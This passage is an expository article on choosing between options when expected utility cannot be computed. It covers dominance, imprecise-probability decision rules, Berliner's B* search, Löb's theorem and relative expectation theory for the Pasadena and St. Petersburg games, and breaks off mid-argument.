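# Choosing by provable comparison when expected utility cannot be computed

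## Why expected utility may be out of reach, and what a proof can supply

Decision theory is the study of how an agent (a person, a company, a computer program) should choose between options when it does not know how each will turn out. The standard rule is to maximise expected utility. The agent gives each possible outcome a utility, which is a number for how good that outcome would be. For each option, it multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds up the products. It then takes the option with the highest total.

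Maximizing expected utility requires a total for every option, and in some choices nobody can supply one. It may still be possible to prove that one option is at least as good as another. Such a proof is a provable comparison, whether or not either option has been given a value. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have built a family of decision rules on these comparisons. The simplest rules use dominance, which means that one option is at least as good as another in every possible state of the world and better in some. The most elaborate are computer programs that choose an action by searching for formal proofs about its consequences, and they can go wrong in ways that ordinary calculation cannot.

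### The standard calculation

Take an option A whose possible outcomes x₁, …, xₙ have probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, and let u(x) be the utility of outcome x. The expected utility of A is

$$EU(A) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \, u(x_i)$$

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives the example of a lottery that pays 100 dollars with probability 0.5, 300 dollars with probability 0.3 and 200 dollars with probability 0.2. If each dollar is worth one unit of utility, the lottery's expected utility is 50 + 90 + 40 = 180. An agent should take it over a sure 150 dollars and give it up for a sure 200.

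Most outcomes have no obvious numerical value, so decision theorists infer utilities from preferences between gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes a traveller who likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least, and who is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is assigned 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must be 3/4. If Amsterdam is assigned 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok must be 4. Both scales are equally valid because the zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer. Only the order of the options and the relative sizes of the gaps between them are meaningful. The standard theory uses values only to compare options, so choosing between them may still be possible when the values cannot be computed.

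### Four ways it fails

Sometimes expected utility is well defined but takes too much computation to find. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, give the example of chess, which a computer with unlimited power could solve by searching the whole tree of possible games. Their main subject, AIXI, is much harder. AIXI is Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent that gives some weight to every environment a program could generate, then takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No program can compute its choices. Leike and Hutter proved that, on the usual definition, no program can even keep revising a guess at those choices so that it is guaranteed to settle eventually on the right answer. Part of the difficulty is that two actions may have exactly the same value. Either will do, but it is hard to establish that they tie. An agent that only has to come within a small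 margin of the best action avoids this problem, and with a different definition of long-run value, a program can approach its choices by endless revision, though they are still not computable. Going further would require a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop running, which no real program can do for all programs.

In other cases there is no finite number to compute. In the St. Petersburg game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and pays the player 2ⁿ dollars if this happens on toss n. The expected payment is ½·2 + ¼·4 + ⅛·8 + …, which is 1 + 1 + 1 + … and grows without limit. The expected utility can still be finite if extra dollars matter less and less to a rich player, but the problem returns if the prizes are in utility instead of money. Other gambles, such as the Pasadena game, have sums that come to different totals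 depending on the order of addition. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) shows that expected utility can also be undefined outside such games. Its result applies to an agent that assigns positive probability to every computable environment compatible with its observations, with a computable positive lower bound on each probability. If the size of the agent's utilities is at least that of some computable function that grows without limit, the expected utility of every action it could take is undefined. If its utility function is itself computable, the sums converge only if utility is bounded.

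The probabilities themselves may be missing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) asks why the probability that the Earth's mean surface temperature will have risen by more than four degrees by 2080 should be 0.75 and not 0.75001. Its cleaner example is an urn, described by Daniel Ellsberg in 1961, that holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No assignment of probabilities fits both preferences, because the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires blue to be more likely than red. Later experiments suggest that this pattern is less common than people used to think, and some theorists explain it by a suspicion that whoever offers the bet has rigged it.

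A harder question than what people actually prefer is whether a perfect reasoner would assign blue a precise probability. On the orthodox view it would, and our own probabilities are vague only because we lack computing power and self-knowledge. The philosopher Mark Kaplan holds that a precise number would claim more than the evidence supports, however clever the reasoner. James Joyce has made a similar statement, which Elga's *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* quotes and argues against. If Kaplan is right, the bet on blue has a range of expected utilities, from 0 to 2/3, instead of a single one. Other people's choices can leave an agent in the same position, for instance in a game with several equilibria (stable ways of playing it) and no sign of which one the players will settle on. The problem also overlaps with uncomputability. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) point out in *Value Under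 Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that no algorithm can tell which programs yield proper probabilities and which stop predicting partway, so AIXI has to include the defective ones among its hypotheses. They argue that one can naturally read the missing probability as total ignorance, which turns AIXI's beliefs into a set of probability distributions.

The least familiar failure arises when the agent's own choice is part of what it has to predict. Suppose the agent is a program and another player has read its source code, as in the models of cooperation between programs that *A primer on provability logic* describes. The other player's action depends on what the agent's code will output, the output depends on the expected utilities, and the expected utilities depend on the other player's action. The agent cannot treat its own action as a known fact when calculating these utilities,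 because that calculation determines the action.

More computing power does not help here, as the program P₀ in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem for Computer Users* (Fenner, 2007) shows. Given the text of any program P, P₀ goes through all possible proofs one by one, looking for a proof that P never halts when run on its own text. If it finds one, it prints "P runs forever" and halts. If P₀ found such a proof when run on its own text, it would halt, and it would have proved something false. So if its rules of proof never lead to contradictions, it finds nothing and runs forever. An onlooker can see this in a few lines, but P₀ could never establish it, however fast the machine or long the search.

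### What survives without the values

Suppose option A is worth X + 3 and option B is worth X + 1, where X is a component they share, such as the future value of company shares the agent will hold either way. Then A is better by 2, even if X would take a century to compute or depends on a probability nobody can defend, because X cancels when we subtract. Ellsberg's urn has the same structure. A bet that pays 1 on "red or yellow" is worth 1/3 + y, where y is the unknown probability of yellow, and a bet that pays 1 on yellow alone is worth y. We know only that y lies between 0 and 2/3, but the first bet is worth exactly 1/3 more than the second.

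The argument requires X to be a finite number and to be the same on both sides. If X is infinite, then X + 3 and X + 1 are both infinite and subtracting one from the other is meaningless, so we have to compare the separate outcomes before adding them up. If the choice of A or B changes X, perhaps because someone has predicted the choice and acted on the prediction, the two Xs do not cancel.

A chooser who wants a proof can therefore aim at different things:

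- **A value for each option.** The agent proves that A is worth 180 and B is worth 150, and then compares the numbers. This gives a full ranking and the size of every gap, and it is unavailable as soon as one of the values is.
- **The comparison itself.** The agent proves that A is worth at least as much as B, without a figure for either. One such proof covers one pair, so showing that an option is the best of ten takes nine comparisons, and for some pairs there may be no proof in either direction.
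- **A threshold.** The agent proves that A is worth at least 100. This needs no other option to compare with, and it is enough for satisficing, which means taking an option that meets a set standard without seeking the best. It leaves open whether something better was on offer.

A proof of the values is the most informative and yields both comparisons and thresholds, but neither of those two is always easier to prove than the other. In the X + 3 example, the agent can prove a comparison but has no evident way to prove a threshold. Leike and Hutter's classification of computable and half-computable quantities includes a case of the reverse. Suppose a program can approximate the value of each option only from below, with estimates that rise towards the true value, and the agent never knows how far they have left to rise. If A is worth more than 100, the agent can confirm this by waiting for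 A's estimate to pass 100. It cannot confirm in this way that A is worth more than B, because however high A's estimate is, B's may still overtake it.

If the program can approximate both values to any accuracy, the agent can prove that A is strictly better than B whenever this is true. It refines the two estimates until their margins of error no longer overlap, which proves that A's value is higher. If the values are equal, the margins always overlap and the procedure never stops. The procedure therefore cannot, in general, confirm that A is at least as good as B, because the two may be tied.

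### Proofs that a machine can check

So far, "proof" has meant any conclusive argument. A program that chooses by searching for proofs needs a stricter definition, which logic provides using formal theories. A formal theory is a fixed set of axioms together with rules for deriving new statements from old ones. The usual rule is modus ponens, which derives "Q" from "P" and "if P then Q". A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a rule. A computer can check a proof because checking requires looking only at the form of the statements, not understanding their meaning.

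The standard theory for this purpose is Peano arithmetic (PA). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, PA has a few axioms for zero, "the next number", addition and multiplication, plus the principle of induction, by which a property holds of every number if it holds of 0 and passes from each number to the next. PA's statements are only about numbers. But programs and proofs are strings of text, and one can encode any string as a number, so statements about what a program does, or about what has a proof, can be written as statements of arithmetic. If a program halts after a million steps, PA can prove that it does.

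A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true. An inconsistent theory is useless to a chooser because, in ordinary logic, a contradiction implies every statement, including both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A". Soundness is a stronger requirement than consistency. Fenner notes that one can add the axiom "P₀ halts when run on P₀" to a sound theory. The enlarged theory is consistent but unsound, because the new axiom is false.

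For any sentence P of arithmetic, □P (read "box P") is the arithmetical sentence stating that P has a proof in the theory under discussion, here PA. The program called FindProof in Fenner's paper takes a sentence, goes through all possible proofs, and halts if it finds a proof of that sentence, so □P is true exactly when FindProof halts on P. A halting oracle would therefore be enough to determine whether any given sentence has a proof. Without one, we can run FindProof, but while it is still running we generally won't know whether it will find a proof.

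### Programs and sentences that refer to themselves

The remaining tool is self-reference, which is routine text processing. Fenner uses a small program, S, that takes a formula with a blank in it and fills the blank with the formula's own text in quotation marks. For any property, we can give S the formula "what S produces from ___ has the property". The output is the sentence: what S produces from "what S produces from ___ has the property" has the property. S produces this very sentence from the quoted formula, so PA can prove that the sentence is true if and only if the sentence has the property. The same device lets a program contain a recipe for its own source code and reason about what that code will do.

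If the property is "has no proof in PA", the result is a sentence G for which PA proves "G if and only if not □G". If PA proved G, it would also prove □G, since a proof of G can be verified within PA. But it would also prove "not □G" from G, which is a contradiction. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is true because it states exactly that.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from the fact that PA can carry out the argument of the last paragraph. If ⊥ stands for a falsehood such as 0 = 1, then "not □⊥" expresses the consistency of PA, and PA proves "if not □⊥, then G". If PA also proved "not □⊥", it would prove G by modus ponens, and from G a contradiction. Hence PA, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency, and the same holds for every consistent formal theory with enough arithmetic. This is no reason to doubt PA. A stronger theory can prove PA's consistency,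 for example PA with "PA is consistent" as an extra axiom, but that theory cannot prove its own consistency.

### Löb's theorem

PA cannot prove in general that it is free of contradictions. It is also limited in what it can prove about the reliability of its proofs of a single sentence C. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that PA proves "if C has a proof in PA, then C", written □C → C, only if PA also proves C itself.

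The derivation requires three facts about PA, which Fenner calls adequacy, formal modus ponens and formal adequacy. By adequacy, if PA proves P, it also proves □P. By formal modus ponens, PA proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q). By formal adequacy, PA proves □P → □□P. The derivation also requires a self-referential sentence L, built as above, for which PA proves that L is equivalent to □L → C. In words, L is "if this sentence has a proof, then C". Yudkowsky (2020), in *(The Cartoon Guide to) Löb's Theorem*, compares it with "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists", from which it seems to follow that Santa Claus exists. L causes no such paradox because it concerns provability in PA, not truth.

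Now suppose that PA proves □C → C. Then PA proves each of these lines:

1. L → (□L → C), which is half of the equivalence that defines L.
2. □(L → (□L → C)), by adequacy from line 1.
3. □L → □(□L → C), by formal modus ponens from line 2.
4. □L → (□□L → □C), by formal modus ponens applied to the right-hand side of line 3.
5. □L → □□L, by formal adequacy.
6. □L → □C, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □L → C, from line 6 and the supposition □C → C.
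8. L, because L is equivalent to line 7.
9. □L, by adequacy from line 8.
10. C, from lines 7 and 9.

The supposition does its work only at line 7. Everything before that holds for any C at all, true or false.

Löb's theorem is surprising because □C → C looks harmless. Anyone who trusts PA to prove only truths believes it for every C. When C is "1 + 2 = 5", for example, the conditional is "if PA proves that 1 + 2 = 5, then 1 + 2 = 5". This is true because PA has no such proof. But if PA could prove this conditional, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove that 1 + 2 = 5. The theorem restricts which instances of □C → C can be proved in PA, but it doesn't cast doubt on the truth of any of them. Gödel's second theorem is the special case in which C is ⊥, because □⊥ → ⊥ is another way of writing "not □⊥".

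Löb was answering a question from Leon Henkin, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* dates to 1952. Gödel's sentence amounts to "I have no proof", and Henkin asked about a sentence C that amounts to "I have a proof". C is true if it has a proof and false if it doesn't, and neither case leads to a contradiction, so it isn't obvious which one holds. C is equivalent to its own provability, so PA proves □C → C, and by Löb's theorem PA therefore proves C.

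The same thing happens with programs, where it bears directly on choice. Suppose a program searches for a proof in PA that it will halt, and halts as soon as it finds one. The program does halt, even though nothing seems to get it started. PA proves from the code that if there is a proof that the program halts, the program will find that proof and halt. This is □C → C, where C is "the program halts". By Löb's theorem, PA then proves that the program halts, so the search succeeds. P₀, by contrast, looked for a proof that it would run forever and found none. If we replace "halts" with "takes action A", the program becomes an agent that takes an action because it finds a proof that it will. This can be useful, but it can also lead an agent to take five dollars when ten are available, as in the 5-and-10 problem.

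## Settling a choice with dominance and bounds

Statewise dominance is the simplest provable comparison, because the agent only has to compare the options one state at a time. Suppose two insurance policies cost the same and differ only in that one also covers theft. The policy with theft cover is better if there is a theft and just as good if there isn't, so the agent can tell that it dominates the other without knowing the probability of theft. Safe improvements between games use the same idea, with ways of playing a game in place of states.

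The comparison assumes that the choice doesn't affect which state occurs. A town deciding whether to build a flood barrier can't assume this, because the barrier makes a flood less likely. If the town ignored that effect, not building would appear to dominate building, since the money spent on the barrier would be wasted whether or not a flood came. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, calls this assumption act-state independence, and all the decision rules he compares rely on it.

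Dominance rarely settles a real choice, because the options people deliberate about usually have different strengths. For example, an umbrella is useful in the rain but a nuisance in the sun. Dominance cannot rule out an option that does better than all the others in even one state, however unlikely that state is and however badly the option does in other states.

A little extra knowledge can help a lot, as Pease and Whitmeyer (2024), in *How to Make an Action Better*, show. Their chooser, Alice, prefers option a to option b, and each pays one sum of money in sun and another in rain. An observer knows that she likes more money better than less, but knows neither her probability of sun nor her attitude to risk. Someone now replaces a with a new option. The observer can be sure that Alice still prefers it to b only if it pays at least as much in every state as one of the two original options,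 which is dominance again. But suppose the observer also knows that Alice is risk-averse. Let a pay 10 in sun and 0 in rain, and let b pay 2 in sun and 6 in rain. An option that pays 6 in sun and 3 in rain dominates neither of them, but it lies exactly halfway between them, and a risk-averse Alice who prefers a to b must also prefer this option to b. An Alice who enjoys risk need not. (Stochastic dominance, which compares the options' chances of reaching each level of payoff, is also easier to satisfy than statewise dominance, but it requires probabilities.)

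### Bounding values and bounding differences

An agent that cannot justify an exact probability can often justify a range. Suppose state 1 has probability p, between 0.3 and 0.8, and state 2 has probability 1 − p. Option f gives a utility of 10 in state 1 and 0 in state 2. Option g gives 6 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. Neither option dominates the other. The expected utility of f is 10p, which is between 3 and 8. The expected utility of g is 6p + (1 − p) = 1 + 5p, which is between 2.5 and 5.

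One way to use these ranges is interval dominance, which ranks one option above another if the first option's lower bound on expected utility exceeds the second's upper bound. This test does not settle the choice here, because the expected utility of f could be as low as 3 and that of g as high as 5.

However, f is worth 3 only if p is 0.3, and g is worth 5 only if p is 0.8. No single value of p makes both true. If we subtract before looking for the bounds, we get

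$$EU(f) - EU(g) = 10p - (1 + 5p) = 5p - 1$$

which lies between 0.5 and 3. So f is better than g by at least 0.5 whatever p is within its range. Subtracting the separate ranges gives only that the difference lies between −2 and 5.5, which is true but doesn't tell the agent what to choose. Both options depend on the same unknown p, so part of the uncertainty cancels, as the shared component X did between X + 3 and X + 1. Bounding each value separately throws this information away.

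Under maximality, a rule associated with the statistician Peter Walley, one option beats another if the lower bound on the expected difference, the first minus the second, is positive. An option is maximal, and so permissible, if no other option beats it. If one option beats another under interval dominance, it also does so under maximality, because if the lowest value of f exceeded the highest value of g, the difference would always be positive. The f and g example shows that the reverse does not hold.

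Interval dominance can fail to reject an option that is worse in every state. The philosopher Jake Chandler gives an example with two states in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*. One option yields 2 in the first state and 4 in the second, and the other yields 1 and 3. If the agent knows nothing about the probabilities, the first option's expected utility could range from 2 to 4 and the second's from 1 to 3. These ranges overlap, so interval dominance rejects neither option, although the second always yields 1 less. Troffaes avoids the problem by discarding dominated options before applying any other rule.

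A third rule, E-admissibility, comes from the philosopher Isaac Levi. It permits any option that has the highest expected utility under at least one of the allowed probabilities. With two options, this gives the same answer as maximality, but with three the rules can give different answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this by treating each allowed way of evaluating the options as a member of a committee. If one member ranks A above B above C, and another ranks C above B above A, then B is maximal because the members do not agree on any one option that is better than B, but it is not E-admissible because neither member ranks it first.

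Troffaes compares the rules using six bets on a coin whose probability of heads is between 0.28 and 0.70. None of these bets dominates another.

| Option | Heads | Tails | Range of expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 |

Interval dominance rejects only option 4, which is worth at most 2.30, while option 5 pays a sure 2.35. Maximality also rejects option 6. Options 1 and 6 have nearly the same range, but option 6 pays 0.1 more on heads and 0.3 less on tails, so option 1 is better by at least 0.02 at every allowed probability. E-admissibility rejects option 5 as well. Option 2 is best when the probability of heads is below 0.4, option 3 is best from 0.4 to 2/3, and option 1 is best above 2/3, so option 5 is never best.

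The case for giving up option 5 is less obvious, since no single alternative always beats it. Option 3 is worth only 2.30 if the probability of heads is 0.3, and options 1 and 2 are worth only 2 each if it is 0.5. But the agent could choose at random, taking option 2 with probability 1/5 and option 3 with probability 4/5. The expected payoff is then 2.4 whether the coin lands heads or tails, which beats option 5. If the agent counts all such random mixtures as options, maximality and E-admissibility always agree.

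Levi defends E-admissibility against "maximalists", who allow choices that are not best under any probability, and also against people who require such choices. Γ-maximin, a common cautious rule, picks the option whose lowest expected utility is highest, which is option 5 in the coin example. For an agent that wants proofs, maximality has the advantage of identifying a particular better option for each one it rejects. Under E-admissibility, an agent that is unwilling to randomise may be able to prove that an option is never best, yet have no single option to replace it.

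The rules also differ in how much calculation they require. With n options, interval dominance needs an upper and a lower bound for each option, or 2n bounds. Maximality needs a bound for each ordered pair, or n² − n. For ten options, that is 20 bounds for interval dominance and 90 for maximality. The two stricter tests would also reject every option that interval dominance rejects, so Troffaes suggests using interval dominance as a quick first filter.

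### Searching until one move is provably best

In a game like chess, the ranges come from unfinished calculation rather than unknown probabilities. Hans Berliner, a chess master and computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, designed a search method called B* that works with such ranges, and published it in a journal in 1979. In an earlier technical report, *The B\* Tree Search Algorithm* (1978), he complained that existing programs had no natural stopping point and searched to a preset depth or for a preset time. Even when a position had only one sensible move, they refuted all the others to the full depth or went on analysing the good one indefinitely.

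B* gives each position an optimistic value and a pessimistic value, which are meant to be upper and lower bounds on what the position is really worth to the player. It then works as follows:

1. If one move's pessimistic value is at least as high as the optimistic value of every other move, stop and play that move.
2. Otherwise, choose a strategy. The search can try to prove the best move, by raising the pessimistic value of the most promising one. Or it can try to disprove the rest, by lowering the optimistic values of its rivals.
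3. Look further ahead along the chosen move, use what turns up to update the bounds of the positions leading to it, and return to step 1.

The stopping condition is interval dominance, except that it allows ties. The two strategies can take very different amounts of work. To raise a move's lower bound, the search has to check every reply the opponent could make, because the opponent will pick the most damaging one. To lower a move's upper bound, it only has to find one strong reply.

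Suppose a player has three moves, A, B and C. At the start, A is worth between 4 and 9, B between 3 and 7, and C between 2 and 6. The search could try to raise A's lower bound to 7, or to bring the upper bounds of B and C down to 4. It could also try to make the bounds meet in between, such as at 6. It first examines A and finds that the opponent has three replies, which leave the player with 6 to 9, 7 to 8 and 8 to 9. The opponent can hold A to 8 but cannot push it below 6, so A is now worth between 6 and 8. Next, the search examines B and finds a reply that leaves the player with at most 5.

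| | Move A | Move B | Move C |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4 to 9 | 3 to 7 | 2 to 6 |
| After examining A | 6 to 8 | 3 to 7 | 2 to 6 |
| After examining B | 6 to 8 | 3 to 5 | 2 to 6 |

The search can stop here. It has proved that A is at least as good as B and C without finding the exact value of any of them or exploring beyond C.

Berliner tested several versions of B* on 1,600 artificial game trees against a simple baseline search that always pursued the most promising line. On trees where the baseline had to examine more than 1,000 positions, the best version of B* needed about a third as many. A target in the middle worked slightly better than one at either end. The best version failed to finish on 71 of the trees, compared with 226 for the baseline. Most of these failures came from near-ties, where the remaining range was small but further search did not shrink it. When he let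 the program replace any range of 2 or less with its midpoint, nearly all of them disappeared. An agent that accepts a small error can therefore avoid most of these failures, as it can with AIXI's tied actions.

The result is a proof only if the bounds are valid, and the artificial trees mostly guaranteed this. When Berliner made some of the bounds wrong, the search took 5 to 10 percent more effort, but that figure doesn't show how often it then picked a worse move. Good bounds may also be hard to find. In a two-player game, one side's optimistic estimate is the other side's pessimistic one, but the 8-puzzle has only one player, who slides tiles into order. Berliner could not devise a useful upper bound on the number of moves left in that puzzle unless the solution was already close.

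Alpha-beta pruning, which is older and much more widely used than B*, also saves work by proving comparisons. It searches to a chosen depth, gives each position there a single estimated value, and tracks the best result each side can already guarantee. If move A is worth 6 and the program finds a reply that holds move B to 5, it ignores all the other replies to B, because they can't raise B's value above 5. The chosen move is as good as the one a full search to the same depth would choose. With 30 moves in every position and a depth of six, a full search evaluates 729 million final positions, while alpha-beta evaluates about 54,000 if it always tries the best move first. However, it treats the estimates at the final depth as exact, so it proves that a move is best only relative to those estimates. B* tracks how uncertain the estimates are, but needs two for each position. The Chessprogramming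 wiki names HiTech as a chess program that used B* and later a probabilistic version of it.

The f and g example suggests a limitation of B*. If the values of two moves both depend on whether the same distant pawn can be stopped, their ranges may overlap even though one move is better in either case. B* has to keep searching until the ranges no longer overlap, while a method that bounded the difference between the two values could stop earlier.

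### When no option wins

If the probability of state 1 could be as low as 0.1, the difference between f and g would range from −0.5 to 3, so neither option would beat the other and the two would be incomparable on the agent's assumptions. Weaker assumptions can leave more options incomparable. If the agent allows every probability from 0 to 1, it can prove little beyond statewise dominance. Assuming one exact probability lets it rank every option, but it may have no good reason for choosing that number. A comparison proved for a wide range remains valid if the agent later narrows the range.

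Incomparable options are not equally good, because if two options were equally good, a small bonus to one would make it better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who cannot rank a military career against the priesthood, and still cannot when the military salary is raised slightly. Similarly, with Ellsberg's urn, adding 0.01 to the bet on red does not make it provably better than the bet on blue.

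An agent that still has to act can search for tighter bounds, if they are worth the effort, or fall back on a default. Γ-maximin is one default, and it usually leaves a single option. Levi proposed further tests in sequence, in which the agent first keeps the E-admissible options that best keep its choices open, then takes the one among them with the best worst outcome. A simpler default is to stay with the status quo unless another option is provably better.

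Elga argues that rules which leave so much open permit plainly irrational behaviour. Suppose an agent cares only about money and thinks the probability of rain tomorrow is somewhere between 10% and 80%. Someone offers it two bets, one right after the other, and tells it about both in advance. Bet A loses 10 dollars if it rains and wins 15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins 15 dollars if it rains and loses 10 if it doesn't. Taken alone, Bet A has an expected value between −5 and 12.5 dollars, and Bet B between −7.5 and 10. Neither is provably better or worse than refusing, so the agent may refuse both, even though accepting both would have earned it 5 dollars for certain. Elga concludes that a perfectly rational agent must have exact probabilities.

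He also rejects several repairs. One is to bet as though the probability were 45%, the midpoint of the agent's range. But if the evidence doesn't justify a belief of exactly 45%, it is hard to see how it could justify betting at exactly those odds. Another is to narrow the range to fit whatever the agent has just done. Then someone who chose to wear a raincoat would have to become more confident of rain, although the choice is no evidence about the weather.

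Defenders of imprecise probabilities have replied in different ways. Elga reports that Levi accepts the consequence because he sees no obligation to use the same probability in two separate decisions. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that an agent without exact probabilities can make reasonable sequences of choices.

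Chandler points out that the agent never faces a direct choice between accepting both bets and refusing both, so the ban on dominated options does not apply. He also proves that an agent using Γ-maximin will take at least one of the bets if it remembers its first choice and correctly expects to stay rational and keep the same beliefs. With the range of 10% to 80%, the agent can reason backwards. If it refuses A, it will also refuse B, because B might have an expected value of −7.5, and end up with nothing. If it accepts A, it will also accept B, because that turns a possible expected loss into a sure gain of 5. It therefore accepts A. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) lists among his errors his earlier statement that a rule of this kind could allow an agent to refuse both bets.

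This defence does not extend to interval dominance, maximality or E-admissibility. Chandler shows that all three can still permit the agent to refuse both A and B. They are so permissive that the agent cannot predict its second choice. Suppose it thinks it is equally likely to accept or refuse B. If the probability of rain is 80%, refusing A is worth 5 on average and accepting it is worth 0, so the agent may refuse A. If the probability of rain is 10%, refusing B is better than accepting it, so the agent may refuse B as well when it is offered.

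The objection is strongest against an agent that evaluates each bet separately. The value of each bet ranges widely, but their sum is exactly 5 because the uncertainty about rain cancels. An agent that compared whole plans before the first bet would see that accepting both bets dominates refusing both. It would then have to follow the plan through, and Elga doubts that rationality can require this. The agent cares only about money, and after it has refused A, Bet B offers the same money as it would if A had never been offered. He argues that refusing B must therefore be permissible in both cases or in neither. Supporters of resolute choice reply that a rational agent sometimes has to keep to its plan even when doing so does not particularly serve its desires at that moment.

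## Comparing options whose expected utilities are infinite or undefined

A gamble can have no expected utility even when the agent knows every probability exactly. Nover and Hájek's *Vexing expectations* (2004) describes one such gamble, the Pasadena game. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss n, the player receives (−1)ⁿ⁻¹ · 2ⁿ/n dollars, where a negative amount is a loss. Each dollar is worth one unit of utility.

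| First heads on toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 2 | −2 | 8/3 | −4 | 32/5 |
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 |
| Payoff × probability | 1 | −1/2 | 1/3 | −1/4 | 1/5 |

In this order, the products in the bottom row add up to the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. Reordering them can give any other total, such as 10 or −1,000, because the sum of the positive products (1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + …) grows without limit and the sum of the negative ones falls without limit. To reach 10, you can add positive products until the sum passes 10, then one negative product, then positive ones until the sum passes 10 again, and so on. This process eventually uses every product, and the sum converges on 10 because the overshoots shrink towards zero as the products do.

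Reordering the table doesn't change the game, so Nover and Hájek conclude that the game has no expected utility. One objection to insisting on the order of the tosses is that a wheel with slots of the right sizes could offer the same prizes with the same probabilities, and its slots would have no natural starting point.

The Altadena game pays one dollar more than the Pasadena game in every outcome. It therefore dominates the Pasadena game and is plainly better, but neither game has an expected utility. The usual axioms of rational preference don't require ranking Altadena higher. *Complex Expectations* (Hájek and Nover, 2008) discusses Terrence Fine's proof that the axioms are consistent with any finite values for the two games, including a higher value for Pasadena.

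### Adding up the differences

Mark Colyvan's relative expectation theory, published in 2008, compares two options without valuing either. If option A yields outcome aᵢ in state i, option B yields bᵢ, and the state has probability pᵢ, then the relative expected utility of A over B is

$$REU(A,B) = \sum_{i} p_i \,\bigl(u(a_i) - u(b_i)\bigr)$$

A is at least as good as B if this sum is zero or more. For Altadena over Pasadena, every difference is 1, so the sum is ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1. The theory also ranks the St. Petersburg game below Colyvan's Petrograd game, which pays one dollar more in every outcome, although both have infinite expected utility. Maximality also subtracts before aggregating, but this theory subtracts within each state, where both payoffs are finite.

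The theory can also compare options when neither dominates the other. Suppose a game pays 3 dollars more than the Pasadena game if the first toss lands heads and 1 dollar less otherwise. Neither game dominates, but the new one is better by ½ · 3 − ½ · 1 = 1. When both options have finite expected utilities, the theory gives the difference between those utilities.

Colyvan and Hájek, in *Making Ado Without Expectations*, accept that the theory solves only some of the problems. For example, it does not determine whether to play the Pasadena game or do nothing. Doing nothing always pays zero, so the differences between the two options' payoffs are just the Pasadena payoffs, and their probability-weighted sum still depends on the order in which the terms are added.

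Relative expectation theory also requires each state to have the same probability whichever option the agent takes. Meacham's *Difference Minimizing Theory* gives an example in which you can bet 2 units or 1 unit on tails at even odds, and a friend will toss the coin. If you make the big bet, the friend will notice and use a coin that lands tails two times in three. If you make the small bet, the friend will use a fair coin. The big bet has an expected utility of 2/3 and the small one 0, so the ordinary rule favors the big bet, but relative expectation theory doesn't apply because the probability of tails depends on which bet you make.

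### When the games use different coins

Suppose the Altadena game uses a silver coin and the Pasadena game a gold one. A state must then specify how both coins land, which pairs each Altadena payoff with every possible Pasadena payoff. The positive differences sum to infinity and the negative ones to negative infinity, so the theory gives no answer, even though using a different coin doesn't change the probability of any Altadena payoff.

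Colyvan and Hájek suggest matching states that have the same probability, such as heads on a coin with an even number on a die. Meacham objects that if the coin is slightly biased, the probabilities no longer match and the options can no longer be compared this way, although such a small bias should hardly matter.

The answer can also depend on how the agent divides up the states. Suppose the St. Petersburg game pays 2ⁿ as before, and a second game, Double or Two, adds one toss at the end and pays 2ⁿ⁺¹ on heads and 2 on tails. Both games pay 2 with probability ½, 4 with probability ¼, 8 with probability ⅛ and so on, so they have the same distribution. But for any given n, Double or Two pays (2ⁿ⁺¹ + 2)/2 = 2ⁿ + 1 on average, which is 1 more than St. Petersburg pays. An agent that treats only n as the state, and averages over the extra toss, finds Double or Two better by 1. An agent that includes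 the extra toss in the state gets no answer, and one that pairs equal payoffs finds no difference.

In 2009, Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane used games like these to argue against the seemingly indisputable principle that an agent should be indifferent between options with the same distribution. Meacham gives a simplified version of the argument, with payoffs half as large as those here. It requires a third game, Two or Double, which swaps heads and tails on the extra toss.

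1. All three games have the same distribution, so by the principle the agent is indifferent between them.
2. If the agent is indifferent between two games, then receiving one and paying out the other is worth 0. So "Double or Two minus St. Petersburg" is worth 0, and so is "St. Petersburg minus Two or Double".
3. The agent is therefore indifferent between these two exchanges, and the first minus the second is also worth 0.
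4. But the first minus the second is Double or Two plus Two or Double, minus two St. Petersburg games. That pays 2ⁿ⁺¹ + 2 − 2 · 2ⁿ = 2 however the coins land, and a sure gain of 2 is not worth 0.

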